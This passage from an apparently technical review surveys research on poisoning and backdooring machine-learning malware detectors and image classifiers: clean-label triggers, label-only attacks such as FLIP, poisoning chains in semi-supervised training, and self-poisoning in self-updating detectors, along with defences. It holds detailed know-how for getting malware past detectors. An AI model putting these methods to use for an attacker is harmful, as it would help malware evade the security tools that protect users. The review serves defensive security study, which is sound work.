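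They also wrote a tool that builds a trigger into real programs, and tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious ones. The tool added the trigger for the boosted trees to 75 of the harmless programs and 77 of the malicious ones. Most of the failures were programs already larger than the file size in the trigger. The researchers then ran the altered programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer for observing suspicious software. All 75 harmless programs still counted as benign, and two commercial antivirus products did not change their verdicts. Of the 77 altered malicious programs, 47 still behaved maliciously, compared with 93 of the 100 originals. An attacker needs only one working malicious program, and attackers who write new malware can design it around the trigger.

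The method also worked on other kinds of files. Against a detector for malicious PDFs, Severi reports an average success rate of 79% with 1.5% poisoning. Against a detector for Android malware, the rate was 57% with 2% poisoning, although the attacker could only add entries to an app's lists of permissions and required hardware.

In a retest on newer data, the attack's success depended heavily on which harmless files were poisoned. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, again poisoned 1% of the training set and attacked boosted trees. They used 17 features on EMBER data from 2018 and 19 features on the 64-bit Windows programs in *EMBER2024*. When they put a trigger of rare values into randomly chosen harmless files, it succeeded 78% of the time on the older data but only 16% on the newer data. When they chose harmless files that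 resembled malware, the rates rose to 98% on the older data and 99% on the newer data.

A filter that looks for unusual files found every poisoned file when the attack used rare values. With more ordinary values, the attack on the newer data still succeeded 99% of the time, and the filter found only a tenth of the poisoned files. Utomo and colleagues changed only the lists of features and built no working programs, so these rates may be too high for a real attack.

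### Why a string of bytes is harder to plant

Some detectors read a program's raw bytes and work out their own features. D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues attacked two such neural networks, MalConv and AvastNet, in *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors* (2023). They first trained each network on 500,000 programs, then poisoned an update of about 64,000. Their simplest trigger was a random string of bytes, added where it would not affect how the program ran.

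With correct labels, MalConv barely learned the trigger. Even when 30% of the update was poisoned, it missed only 8.5% of the malware with the trigger, compared with about 4% after a clean update. AvastNet was more vulnerable, missing up to 39%, but its results rose and fell irregularly as the researchers added more poisoned data.

The researchers then allowed the attacker to change labels as well. They put the trigger into malware and labelled it benign. With 30% poisoning, 91% of the malware with the trigger got past MalConv and 90% got past AvastNet. Accuracy on ordinary files fell by seven percentage points for MalConv and four for AvastNet, which a company might notice. A gentler version of the attack did not reduce detection of ordinary malware, and still got 79% of the malware with the trigger past MalConv and 82% past AvastNet.

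Severi and colleagues did much better with correct labels partly because their attacker sets features that already strongly influence the model. A random string of bytes has no such influence at first. D'Onghia and colleagues suggest that the networks may discard the string early on because their pooling layers pass on only the strongest signals.

The other reason is how a network learns from its errors. Suppose a detector gives a harmless program a 1% chance of being malicious. If the label is "benign", the error is only 0.01, and the network has almost nothing left to learn from the program, with or without a trigger. If the detector gives a malicious program a 99% chance, and an attacker has labelled that program "benign" too, the error is 0.99. Under the usual training rule, the second program pushes the network's score towards "benign" 99 times as hard as the first. If many such programs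 share a trigger, the network can reduce its error most easily by learning the trigger.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry had already reported this problem with images in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019). When they added a trigger only to correctly labelled images, the attack failed for nearly every type of image, even at 25% poisoning. It worked once they also altered the images slightly to make them harder to recognise, because the network could no longer rely on the content alone and learned the trigger. Later attacks on image classifiers need far less poison. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 95.7% with 20 correctly labelled images, or 0.04% of the training set.

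Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, applied the same idea to programs. Their attacker can submit files to the detector before an update and see its scores. The attacker changes parts of a harmless program that do not affect how it runs until the detector scores it as probably malicious, and then adds the trigger. With 1% poisoning, or 320 programs, a trigger alone succeeded against MalConv 5% of the time. With the extra changes, the rate was 73% or 65%, depending on the insertion method.

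The results behind these averages varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points across five runs. The attack was much less effective against MalConvGCG, a later version of the network, where the success rate rose only from 10% to 14%. But the extra changes raised the rate above 90% in several tests that used more elaborate triggers from earlier research, including some tests on MalConvGCG.

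A program that looks malicious to one detector might also look malicious to the engines that label it, and a "malicious" label would spoil the attack. Xin and colleagues therefore sent 200 of their altered programs to VirusTotal. Only 1% reached the *EMBER2024* threshold of five detections. When they built the changes from pieces of real malware instead of random bytes, 97% reached it, and the attack no longer worked. They checked that the altered programs still had a valid structure, but did not run them.

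D'Onghia and colleagues found another way to plant a backdoor with correct labels. Their trigger was a pattern in the features that MalConv computes internally, rather than a fixed string, and different bytes can produce it in different programs. For an attacker with a complete copy of the network, poisoning just 0.1% of the update was enough to get all malware with the trigger past the detector. An attacker who knew the network's design but not its trained parameters or its data got 32% through by poisoning 9% of the update. One who also knew a fifth of the original training data got 38% through by poisoning 3%.

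### Labels that imitate a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by changing only the training labels, even though the trigger never appears in the training data. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) presents a method for doing this, called FLIP. In the main test, the goal was to make a classifier mistake any truck with the trigger for a deer.

The attacker first privately trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, using pictures of trucks that contain the trigger and are labelled "deer". The victim never receives this model or its pictures. At many points during training, the attacker records the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

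Next, the attacker looks for labels that would move a model along the same path without the trigger. Starting from a recorded set of parameters θ, the attacker compares two small training steps. One uses the pictures with the trigger and leads to new parameters θ′. The other uses the original pictures with labels that the attacker can adjust, and leads to φ. FLIP adjusts the labels to reduce

> ‖θ′ − φ‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²,

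which is the squared distance between the two end points, divided by the squared length of the backdoored step. If the value is 0, the labels move the model exactly as the trigger did. If the labels do not move the model at all, φ equals θ and the value is 1. The attacker repeats this at many points on the path. At this stage a label can be a mixture, such as 70% "truck" and 30% "deer".

In the last step, FLIP turns the mixtures into ordinary labels. It ranks the pictures by how strongly the adjusted label favours a wrong answer over the right one, then changes the labels of only the highest-ranked pictures. The attacker decides how many to change.

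FLIP approximately solves the nested optimisation problem that poisoning attackers face when they can change only the labels. It compares single training steps, so the attacker does not have to repeat the victim's whole training for every set of labels. This works because a training step adds up the effects of many pictures, so a group of ordinary pictures with well-chosen wrong labels can move the model in nearly the same direction as pictures with the trigger. Jha and colleagues also tried changing the labels of pictures that resembled the trigger. This worked no better than relabelling random trucks, and both methods needed about ten times as many labels as FLIP.

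The table shows how often the classifier identified trucks with the trigger as deer. The classifier was a ResNet-32 neural network trained on the 50,000 small training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes.

| Trigger | 150 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | 1,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint wave pattern over the whole picture | 12.4% | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
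| Small patches in the four corners | 28.4% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Three altered pixels | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 29.9% |

With the wave pattern and 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the total, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. The attack was weaker on some other networks, such as VGG, where changing the same number of labels gave a success rate of 48%.

In these tests the attacker knew the victim's pictures and type of network. With 1,500 labels changed, labels designed for ResNet-32 still worked 98% of the time on the related ResNet-18. The rate fell to 40% when the victim retrained only the last layer of a large network that someone else had trained. Knowing only some of the victim's pictures weakened the attack more than guessing the wrong network did.

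Jha and colleagues also studied knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers that a "teacher" model gives to clean pictures. People had thought this protected against backdoors. When the researchers put an ordinary backdoor into a teacher, the trigger worked on the teacher 99.9% of the time but on its student only 0.2%. When they gave the student the mixed labels from FLIP instead, the backdoor carried over. Automated labelling often works like distillation, in that one model trains on labels or probabilities produced by another.

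### What each attacker needs from the pipeline

Two recent studies changed labels in security data, but neither tried to plant a backdoor through labels alone. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), researchers changed between 10% and 100% of the labels at random in an experiment on seven malware families, without a trigger. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) deals with models that classify a new row of a table by consulting labelled rows supplied at the time. In one experiment, the researchers relabelled malicious rows as benign to lower the model's general accuracy. They also planted a backdoor by changing both the rows and the labels. There seems to be no published test of FLIP on malware or network data.

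How well FLIP would work against malware detectors is hard to predict. It relies on the small training steps used for neural networks, whereas many malware detectors are made of decision trees, which are trained differently. An attacker would have to design the labels using a neural network and hope that they also worked on the trees. The poor results with the three-pixel trigger suggest that faint triggers would fail too, although malware authors can choose a strong one.

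An attacker who can change labels may not need a backdoor. It is simpler for them to find their own malware in the training data and mark it benign, so that the detector learns to let that family through. According to Jha and colleagues, attackers can easily carry out this kind of targeted attack, which needs no trigger, through labels alone. A backdoor is more useful to someone who wants to protect malware that does not exist yet, or to sell the trigger to others.

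The table sets out what the two kinds of attacker need to plant a backdoor.

| | Files only | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A feed or product that collects files from strangers | The person, service or model that assigns labels |
| Knowledge | The features that the detector uses, or its scores | Many of the training examples, and a similar model |
| Strongest main result | 97% success with 1% poisoning and 8 freely chosen features | 99.4% success with 2% of labels changed |
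| Trigger in the training data | Yes | No |
| Tested on security data | Yes | Apparently not |

Anyone can upload a file, so an attacker can gain access more easily through files than through labels, but the attack needs many files. The 6,000 poisoned files in the tests by Severi and colleagues made up 1% of a research dataset. The same share of a company's ten million training files would be 100,000. The attacker also needs the engines to keep labelling the files benign, and the company to collect them and select them for training.

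An attacker who changes only labels needs a more privileged position than one who supplies only files. D'Onghia and colleagues mention employees who label data or manage updates, and rival companies whose detection engines some antivirus products use. Volume is less of a problem for such an attacker, because somebody who controls a labelling model can change 2% of ten million labels as easily as 2% of a thousand.

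A company would also need different checks against the two attacks. Experts who relabelled a sample of its training files would find some of the label attacker's changes, but none of the file attacker's programs. A search for tampered files might find those programs but would miss changed labels. The changed labels also do not follow a simple pattern. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), an audit of labels altered by FLIP, counted 1,500 changes in the truck-to-deer attack, of which 203 were on pictures of something other than trucks and 291 used a label other than "deer".

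Label spoofing gives an outsider some control over labels through files alone, by getting benign files labelled malicious. But an attacker who wants malware to go undetected mostly needs malicious files labelled benign. To get those labels from antivirus engines, the malware would first have to evade nearly all of them. An outsider may have a better chance where a single model assigns the labels, including where a detector labels its own training data.

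## Poisoning data that a model labels for itself

In semi-supervised learning, people label a small part of the training data, and the model labels the rest while it trains. An attacker who supplies unlabelled examples can choose ones that lead the model to label them wrongly. The attacker has to fool only that model, whereas label spoofing has to fool several antivirus engines. Researchers have developed these attacks mostly on image classifiers, so their relevance to malware and network traffic classifiers depends on how similarly those are trained.

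### How a model trains on its own answers

Most of the attacks target FixMatch, a method from 2020. FixMatch trains on the labelled pictures in the usual way. At every training step, it also takes a batch of unlabelled pictures and does three things with each one:

1. It makes a lightly altered copy, for example by mirroring the picture, and computes the model's probability for each label.
2. If the highest probability is above a threshold, that label becomes the picture's pseudo-label. A related method, UDA, sets the threshold at 0.95. FixMatch ignores pictures below the threshold until the model becomes more confident about them.
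3. It makes a heavily altered copy, perhaps with different colours and a part covered up, and trains the model to give this copy the same label.

The last step is a form of consistency regularisation, which trains a model to give similar inputs the same label. As training continues, more pictures pass the threshold, and labels spread from the few pictures that people labelled to others.

Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, write the total error that such methods minimise as

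> L = Lₗ + λLᵤ,

where Lₗ is the error on the labelled examples, Lᵤ is the error on the unlabelled ones, and λ sets how much the unlabelled ones count. Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, give the unlabelled part for FixMatch. In slightly simplified notation:

> Lᵤ = Σ mᵢ H(yᵢ, f(S(uᵢ))) / Σ mᵢ.

Here uᵢ is an unlabelled picture, S(uᵢ) is its heavily altered copy, and f(S(uᵢ)) is the list of probabilities the model gives for that copy. The pseudo-label yᵢ comes from the lightly altered copy. The switch mᵢ is 1 if the model's confidence in yᵢ passed the threshold and 0 otherwise. H, the cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to yᵢ. The error is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, and 0.05 if it is 0.95.

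Lᵤ does not include the true label of uᵢ, so if the model confidently assigns a wrong pseudo-label, training reinforces it as strongly as it would a correct one.

### A chain of unlabelled examples

A toy detector shows how an attacker can use this. The detector places every program on a line from 0 to 10 and starts with two labelled programs, a benign one at 1 and a malicious one at 9. In each training round, it gives every unlabelled program within a distance of 1 from a labelled program that program's label. After training, it gives any new program the label of the nearest labelled one.

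An attacker wants the detector to let through a malicious program at 7. The detector would otherwise label it malicious, because 7 is closer to 9 than to 1. Adding only this program to the unlabelled data changes nothing, since no labelled program is within a distance of 1. The attacker therefore also adds programs at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. In the first round, the program at 2 gets the label "benign" from the program at 1. In the second round, the program at 3 gets the label from the program at 2, and in the sixth round the label reaches the target at 7. Without the program at 4, the label would have stopped spreading at 3.

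If real data had only one property, other malware near 8 would probably pass its label to the target first. But pictures and programs have thousands of properties, so a target usually has far more empty space around it.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, built such chains from pictures. The attacker picks a labelled picture x′ that has the desired label, and a target picture x\* that should have a different one. The attacker then adds a series of blends to the unlabelled data:

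> x(α) = (1 − α)x′ + αx\*, with α running from 0 to 1.

At α = 0.25, for example, each pixel is three parts x′ and one part x\*. In one training run, the model recognised the start of the chain after ten epochs (passes through the training data). It then gave the wrong label to one blend after another, and to the target at epoch 80.

Carlini tried eleven ways of spacing the blends, and the best one placed three times as many near x′ as near the target. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, it succeeded in seven attempts out of eight, compared with four for random blends spread evenly along the chain. When he put very few blends near the target, the label typically spread only about nine tenths of the way there.

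### How often the chain worked

Carlini tested the attack on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (604,388 pictures of house numbers) and STL-10 (1,000 labelled pictures and 100,000 unlabelled ones). For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, he kept only 40 labels. The table shows the number of successes in eight attempts, each with a randomly chosen target and wrong label. The percentages are the poisoned share of the unlabelled data. MixMatch is another semi-supervised method. Carlini did not test UDA on STL-10.

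| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.1% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | SVHN, 0.1% | SVHN, 0.5% | STL-10, 0.1% | STL-10, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| UDA | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Overall, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when 0.1% of the data was poisoned and 91% of the time when 0.5% was. For CIFAR-10, 0.1% is about 50 pictures. The models remained as accurate as before on other pictures.

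Seven successes in eight attempts give only a rough estimate, compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 47% and nearly 100%. Carlini also trained 1,600 FixMatch models on CIFAR-10, using half the unlabelled data and a quarter of the training time to save computing power, and 51% of these attacks succeeded. The rate was 85% for some desired labels, such as "bird", and 25% for "horse". He could not explain why some pictures were easier to attack than others.

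The basic attack requires the attacker to know one picture in the labelled set. Without that knowledge, Carlini needed to poison 1% of the data to succeed about half the time. The target was always mislabelled, but often not with the label he wanted, because a blend in the middle of the chain could pass the threshold with a third label and spread that instead. A malware detector with only two labels has no third label, but a blend in the middle of the chain could spread the correct label instead.

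Knowing the model's starting point makes the attack easier. When Carlini gave the attacker a partly trained model that the victim then trained further, poisoning 0.1% of the new data worked in eight attempts out of ten. The attacker could search for a picture that was very close to the target but that the model already gave the desired label, so the chain was much shorter. Customers have a copy of any detector that runs on their own computers, so an attacker may also have the model before it is updated.

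### Are more accurate methods easier to attack?

Carlini compared seven semi-supervised methods on CIFAR-10, with 250 labels and 0.2% of the unlabelled data poisoned. The attack worked more than 80% of the time against the three most accurate methods, MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch. It rarely worked against the four older methods, which were roughly 60% accurate. When he deliberately made the three accurate methods worse by using a smaller model and less training, the attack succeeded less often. He argues that better methods extract more information from the unlabelled data, including the poisoned examples. He acknowledges that he may have unintentionally designed the attack to suit the newer methods, but thinks this unlikely because the attack is so simple.

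Adding labels usually makes a model more accurate, but it often made the attack harder, so more accurate models are not always easier to poison. When Carlini raised the number of labels for CIFAR-10 from 40 to 4,000, successful attacks fell from five in eight to one in eight against MixMatch and from five to two against UDA, but stayed at seven against FixMatch. The danger seems to come from accuracy that a model gains by training on its own labels, so a company that improves its detector this way should expect more exposure than one that pays for more labels.

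### Watching how labels spread

Checking all the unlabelled data by hand would defeat the purpose of leaving it unlabelled, so Carlini looked for automatic ways to find the poisoned pictures. Simple blends are easy to detect because any three pictures from the same chain lie on a straight line when their pixel values are treated as coordinates. Carlini evaded this check by using an image generator to produce natural-looking intermediate pictures instead. With 1% poisoning, this attack succeeded in nine attempts out of ten.

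His stronger defence watches the training itself. An ordinary picture gets its label under the influence of many others, whereas a picture in the chain depends mostly on its neighbours in the chain. Suppose dᵤ(k) is the change in the model's prediction for picture u after epoch k. In slightly simplified form, Carlini measures the link between two pictures u and v as

> I(u, v) = Σ ‖dᵤ(k) − dᵥ(k + 1)‖², summed over the epochs k.

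A value close to zero means that v's predictions repeat u's changes one epoch later. For each picture, the defender averages the five lowest values and removes the picture if the average is very low. In a FixMatch run with 0.2% poisoning, clean pictures averaged about 0.02, and every poisoned picture averaged below 0.0002. The method separated poisoned from clean pictures perfectly in every task that Carlini tried. When an attack failed, the method still found all the poisoned pictures but also removed 0.1% of the clean ones.

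The defender has to train the model twice, once to find the poison and once without it. Carlini expects later attacks to defeat the method, and he did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. The clean pictures that came closest to removal were near-duplicates of one another, because their predictions change together. New malware files are often slight variants of old ones, so the method might mistake whole malware families for a chain of poisoned files and remove useful examples from a detector's training data.

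### Backdoors need the right pseudo-label

Planting a backdoor is harder when the attacker does not control the labels. If the attacker adds a trigger to pictures of cats, ships and horses, the model labels each picture by its content. The trigger then appears with different labels, so the model learns to ignore it.

An earlier attack called DeHiB makes small changes to each picture that are meant to make the model assign the label the attacker wants. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the random alterations in semi-supervised training destroy the effect of these changes. On CIFAR-10, DeHiB succeeded about 1% of the time when the attacker did not have the victim's labelled pictures, and at most 36% when the attacker did.

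Shejwalkar and colleagues' own attack is simpler. To make the model classify any picture with a trigger pattern as a horse, the attacker adds the pattern to pictures of horses. The model correctly labels them "horse" from their content, then trains on them repeatedly. It starts to rely on the pattern, because the pattern is the same in every poisoned picture and easier to learn than the shape of a horse. During training, the researchers observed that the poisoned pictures first received the correct pseudo-label, and the backdoor's success rate rose some time later.

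The trigger also has to survive the training method's alterations to the pictures. The researchers used a faint grid that covers the whole picture, so that enough of it remains when the method covers up a part. They usually poisoned 0.2% of the training data, or 100 pictures for CIFAR-10. The success rate was above 80% in 14 of 18 combinations of dataset and method, and between 50% and 57% in the other four. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

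The attack worked best when the poisoned share was between 0.2% and 0.4%. Above that, the model gave some of the poisoned pictures arbitrary labels, which weakened the link between the trigger and "horse". Standard backdoor defences did little to stop the attack. In a FixMatch test on CIFAR-10, the best of four defences reduced the attack's success rate from 88% to 64%, and accuracy fell by five points.

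### Pictures that are slightly confusing

Connor and Emanuele studied how hard the poisoned pictures should be to recognise. They used FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, poisoned 1% of the data, and put small patches in the four corners as a trigger. They also made the pictures' content less clear, and compared the results with ordinary training in which every poisoned picture had its correct label.

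When the trigger was the only alteration to the poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 74% of the time against FixMatch and 33% of the time against ordinary training. With moderate alterations, the rates rose to 94% for FixMatch and 83% for ordinary training. With strong alterations, the attack became more effective against ordinary training but failed against FixMatch, because the model had given the poisoned pictures many different pseudo-labels and the trigger was no longer associated with a single label.

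The backdoor's success rate also stayed low for much of the training and then rose steeply, at about the same time as nearly all the poisoned pictures got the target label. The model had earlier given some of them a different label with confidence. Connor and Emanuele infer that the model first learns a weak backdoor from the easy pictures, and that the trigger then leads it to give the confusing ones the target label too, which strengthens the backdoor. In one experiment, replacing 25 of 500 moderately altered pictures with strongly altered ones slightly improved the attack, but replacing 125 made it fail.

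They suggest that a defender could discard examples whose pseudo-labels change rapidly, though they did not test this. The defender could also end up discarding clean examples, because pseudo-labels may change in the same way for examples near the boundary between two labels.

The two studies got different results with triggers that cover only part of a picture. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that a trigger should cover the whole picture, after four bright squares succeeded only 10% of the time against FixMatch. The corner patches in the other study worked much better, perhaps because some of them usually survive cropping, or because that study used five times as many poisoned pictures. Covering the whole picture therefore probably helps but isn't necessary.

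### A newer defence and newer targets

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, combined three changes to training. They blurred each picture to weaken the trigger. Early in training, they taught the model which labels an unlabelled picture does not have, instead of which one it has. Later, they blended unlabelled pictures with labelled ones from various classes, so that the trigger appeared with many labels.

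On average, this reduced the success rate of the strongest attacks from 85% to 2%. The method sometimes lowered accuracy in Wang and colleagues' results, although they write that it does not sacrifice accuracy. Against the grid trigger with FixMatch, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 but from 71.1% to 65.4% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

Only part of this would help a malware detector. Blurring has no obvious equivalent for a program. Teaching a model what a file is not would lose most of its value with only two labels, because "not benign" means "malicious". It could still help a model that sorts malware into many families. Blending is more promising, because a defender can average two files' lists of features even if the result doesn't describe a working program.

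Research now also covers models that train without labels. *FIDA* (2026), a paper on face recognition, describes earlier work in which attackers hid triggers that survive the usual alterations in unlabelled pictures. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) considers an attack on a model that sorts pictures into groups by itself, where the attacker can only add a few pictures to the training data.

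### From pictures to files and network traffic

Malware authors could easily get the right pseudo-label for a backdoor. They could add the trigger to harmless programs, as Severi and colleagues did, and the detector, now doing the labelling instead of antivirus engines, would correctly label these programs harmless. Getting the detector to learn the trigger may be harder. In the RAMP experiments, harmless programs worked better as carriers when they looked somewhat malicious, but antivirus engines flagged those that looked too malicious. Connor and Emanuele found much the same tradeoff with images, except that pseudo-labels set the limit instead of antivirus engines.

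Carlini's chain is harder to transfer to programs, because averaging two images gives another image, but averaging the bytes of two programs is very unlikely to give a program. An attacker would need a series of valid files whose features change gradually from those of a harmless program to those of the target. An attacker can freely set so few features of a working program that many of these files might be impossible to make. Network traffic may be more suitable, because a sender can gradually change the size and timing of messages. No published work seems to have tested a chain on either kind of data.

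Security data is also harder than images to alter without changing the correct label. A mirrored picture of a cat still shows a cat, but Apruzzese, Laskov and Tastemirova (2022), in *SoK*, point out that changing a single byte can turn many malicious samples into benign ones. Some security researchers still use altered copies in training. *CRUPL* (2025), for example, combines consistency regularisation with a confidence threshold to detect attacks on electricity grids. Training a detector with only mild alterations would push similar inputs less strongly towards the same label, which could weaken a chain. But a trigger would also be more likely to survive the alterations, so backdoor attacks might become easier.

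The image methods also assume that labelled and unlabelled examples come from similar sources. Security data often breaks this assumption because of concept drift. *C-Score* (2026) warns that when the sources differ, a model's confidence may no longer reliably indicate whether its pseudo-labels are correct.

### Little gain, and one test of the risk

Security classifiers may also gain little from pseudo-labels. Apruzzese and colleagues tested random forests on nine datasets of malware, phishing websites and network attacks. Pseudo-labels alone brought no statistically significant improvement on any of them. On Windows malware, the F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.667 with the labelled files alone and 0.662 with pseudo-labels added. The researchers caution that other methods might do better.

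Islam, Hasan and Rahman (2026), in *Classifier-Dependent Benefits of Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Android Malware Attribution*, found that the benefit of pseudo-labelling depends on the type of model. Pseudo-labels raised a support vector machine's accuracy by 4.4% when 5% of the labels were available, but lowered a random forest's accuracy by 3.1% when 1% were available. If Carlini is right that models are easier to poison when they learn more from unlabelled data, the models that benefit most from pseudo-labels may also be the most exposed, but neither study tested an attack.

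Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-WTC*, trained a neural network to recognise types of network attack, using labels for only 1% of the training records. They poisoned some of the unlabelled traffic by adding a trigger from earlier backdoor research. Their model's accuracy fell from 97.7% in the ordinary test to 93.1% after poisoning. Two competing methods started lower but lost less accuracy, falling from 92.6% to 89.9% and from 90.2% to 88.1%.

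Li and colleagues present this as evidence that their model is robust, because it remained the most accurate of the three. But it also lost the most accuracy, which fits Carlini's finding about accurate methods. Three models are too few to confirm that finding. Li and colleagues do not report how much of the traffic they poisoned or how often the trigger changed a verdict. The test shows that poisoned unlabelled traffic can lower a detector's accuracy, but it does not show whether an attacker could use it to get a chosen attack past the detector.

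## Malware detectors that update themselves

The semi-supervised methods described so far label a fixed set of data during one training run. A malware detector in daily use has to retrain repeatedly, and if it trains on its own verdicts, one month's mistakes become part of the next month's training data. This can ruin a detector even without an attacker. An attacker might also exploit it, though few studies have tested how.

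### Why detectors have to retrain

Malware changes in several ways at once. Wang, Ghoshdastidar and Kinder, who study Android malware, distinguish new families, new variants of known families, and shifts in the whole population of apps. Xu (2018), in *Advanced Malware Detection for Android Platform*, cites a talk in which the Chinese internet company Baidu reported that its detector's true positive rate fell by 7.6% in six months.

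The harm from not updating a detector varies a lot between datasets. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) trained detectors made of boosted decision trees, then either left them unchanged or retrained them every month with correct labels. On Android apps from 2020 and 2021, the unchanged detector had an F1 score of 0.449 and missed 66% of the malware, while the retrained one scored 0.683 and missed 41%. On six months of Windows programs from 2020, retraining raised the F1 score only from 0.992 to 0.996.

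A company that can't label every new file can keep its malware detector up to date in two ways. It can train the detector on its own verdicts, which takes no analyst time but works only if enough of the verdicts are right. Or it can use active learning and pay people to label a few files more reliably.

### DroidEvolver's update loop

*DroidEvolver* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) takes the first approach. This Android malware detector needs correct labels only for its initial training. It contains several models that start from the same labelled apps but use different training algorithms, in the hope that they will not all become outdated at once. The models classify each app by the Android system functions it calls.

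As Xu explains, the detector handles each new app as follows:

1. It measures how much the app resembles earlier apps from the point of view of each model. If the resemblance is too weak, it treats the app as drifting and that model as ageing.
2. The ageing models lose their vote on this app. The other models, which Xu calls young, take a weighted vote, and the result is the verdict.
3. If any model was ageing, the verdict becomes a pseudo-label. The ageing models adjust themselves to fit it, and the detector adds any new system functions to its features.
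4. If no model was ageing, all the models vote and none of them changes.

These updates are small and quick because the models learn from one app at a time instead of retraining on everything. After training on 6,286 apps from 2011, DroidEvolver reached an F1 score of 0.953. Xu and colleagues report that the score then declined by an average of 1.06% a year over five years and 57,539 newer apps.

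The loop has a weak point in its second step, which counts a model as young if the app resembles those the model has processed before. New malware can pass this test by resembling harmless apps. The young models may then vote "benign", and the loop updates the ageing models with that wrong label.

The test data were also unrealistic because about half of the apps were malware (34,722 malicious and 33,294 harmless). In the 2020 and 2021 test data in *ADAPT*, malware made up 4% of the apps.

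### How a detector poisons itself

Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, retested DroidEvolver after removing biases from the original experiment. Its performance soon collapsed through self-poisoning. According to Alam and colleagues, one of the biases was the unrealistic share of malware.

Suppose a malware detector is retrained on the labels it gives to new files. Each month it receives 1,000 files, of which 100 are malicious, and it catches 90% of the malware. The other ten malicious files enter the training data labelled "benign". If the detector also flags 1% of the 900 harmless files by mistake, nine harmless files enter the training data labelled "malicious".

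Ten wrong labels among about 900 "benign" ones can do harm because the ten files are the malware that is hardest for the detector to recognise, not a random sample. They may all belong to one new family. In that case every example of the family in the training data has the wrong label, just as if an attacker had found the files and relabelled them. The retrained detector is then more likely to miss the family's next variants.

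If the detector kept catching 90% of malicious files, 120 of them would enter the training data as "benign" in a year. If the wrong labels made it miss two more files each month than the month before, monthly misses would rise from 10 to 32, and the total would reach 252 of the year's 1,200 malicious files. In the last month, the detector would catch only 68% of new malware. The company could not detect this decline by comparing the detector's verdicts with its pseudo-labels, because they would agree. It would need some labels from another source.

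The share of malware affects which labels are wrong. With 500 malicious files among the 1,000 and the same error rates, five of the 455 files labelled "malicious" would be harmless, or about 1%. With 100 malicious files, nine of the 99 files labelled "malicious" would be harmless, or about 9%. When there is less malware, a smaller share of the "benign" labels is wrong, but the detector has far fewer correct examples of malware to learn from.

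Kan and colleagues also built a more robust version, DroidEvolver++. They still considered pseudo-labels promising, but recommended updating only on high-quality ones. Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues (2024) later tested DroidEvolver++ on Android apps in *MORPH* and measured an average F1 score of 0.233. The updates had made the models slightly worse than they would have been without them.

Adding more pseudo-labels does not necessarily help. *SEED* (2026) compared self-labelling with analysts' labels by scoring performance on later, unseen data. On one Android dataset, self-labelling did worse as the share of labelled data grew. On Windows programs, where drift is often milder, it scored 0.782 with 40% of the data labelled, not far below the 0.821 with analysts' labels.

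### Choosing which verdicts to trust

Three newer methods try to keep wrong verdicts out of the training data. All three also include the original, correctly labelled files in every round of training, so the detector never trains on pseudo-labels alone.

Drift mostly makes a detector miss malware, while false alarms remain rare, so a "malicious" verdict is usually right even when the model's confidence is low. MORPH, a neural network that retrains every month, therefore selects files at random from those it rates at least 60% likely to be malicious. It then adds the same number of "benign" files, choosing only those it rates most likely to be benign.

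In the invented example, it could take at most 99 "malicious" files, and would add the 99 files labelled "benign" with the most confidence, out of about 900. The ten malicious files it missed would probably not be among those 99.

On Android apps, these updates raised the F1 score by 4.07% on average compared with a network that was never updated, and reduced missed malware by 14.78%. On Windows programs, the improvements were 0.83% and 5.74%. MORPH scored 0.538 on the Android apps, more than twice DroidEvolver++'s score, although part of the difference is due to MORPH using a neural network while DroidEvolver++ uses five simple linear models. Alam and colleagues still saw slight self-poisoning towards the end of the test. They also warn that no such method can adapt to a very different new malware family if the detector labels none of that family's files correctly.

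ADAPT also sets a lower bar for "malicious" than for "benign", but moves both bars as the data change. For each label, it computes

> t′ = λμ + (1 − λ)t,

where t is the old confidence threshold, t′ is the new one, μ is the model's average confidence in that verdict on the new files, and λ sets how fast the threshold moves. If t is 0.70, μ has fallen to 0.60 and λ is 0.5, the new threshold is 0.65. This lets ADAPT keep learning from new malware that makes the model less sure of itself.

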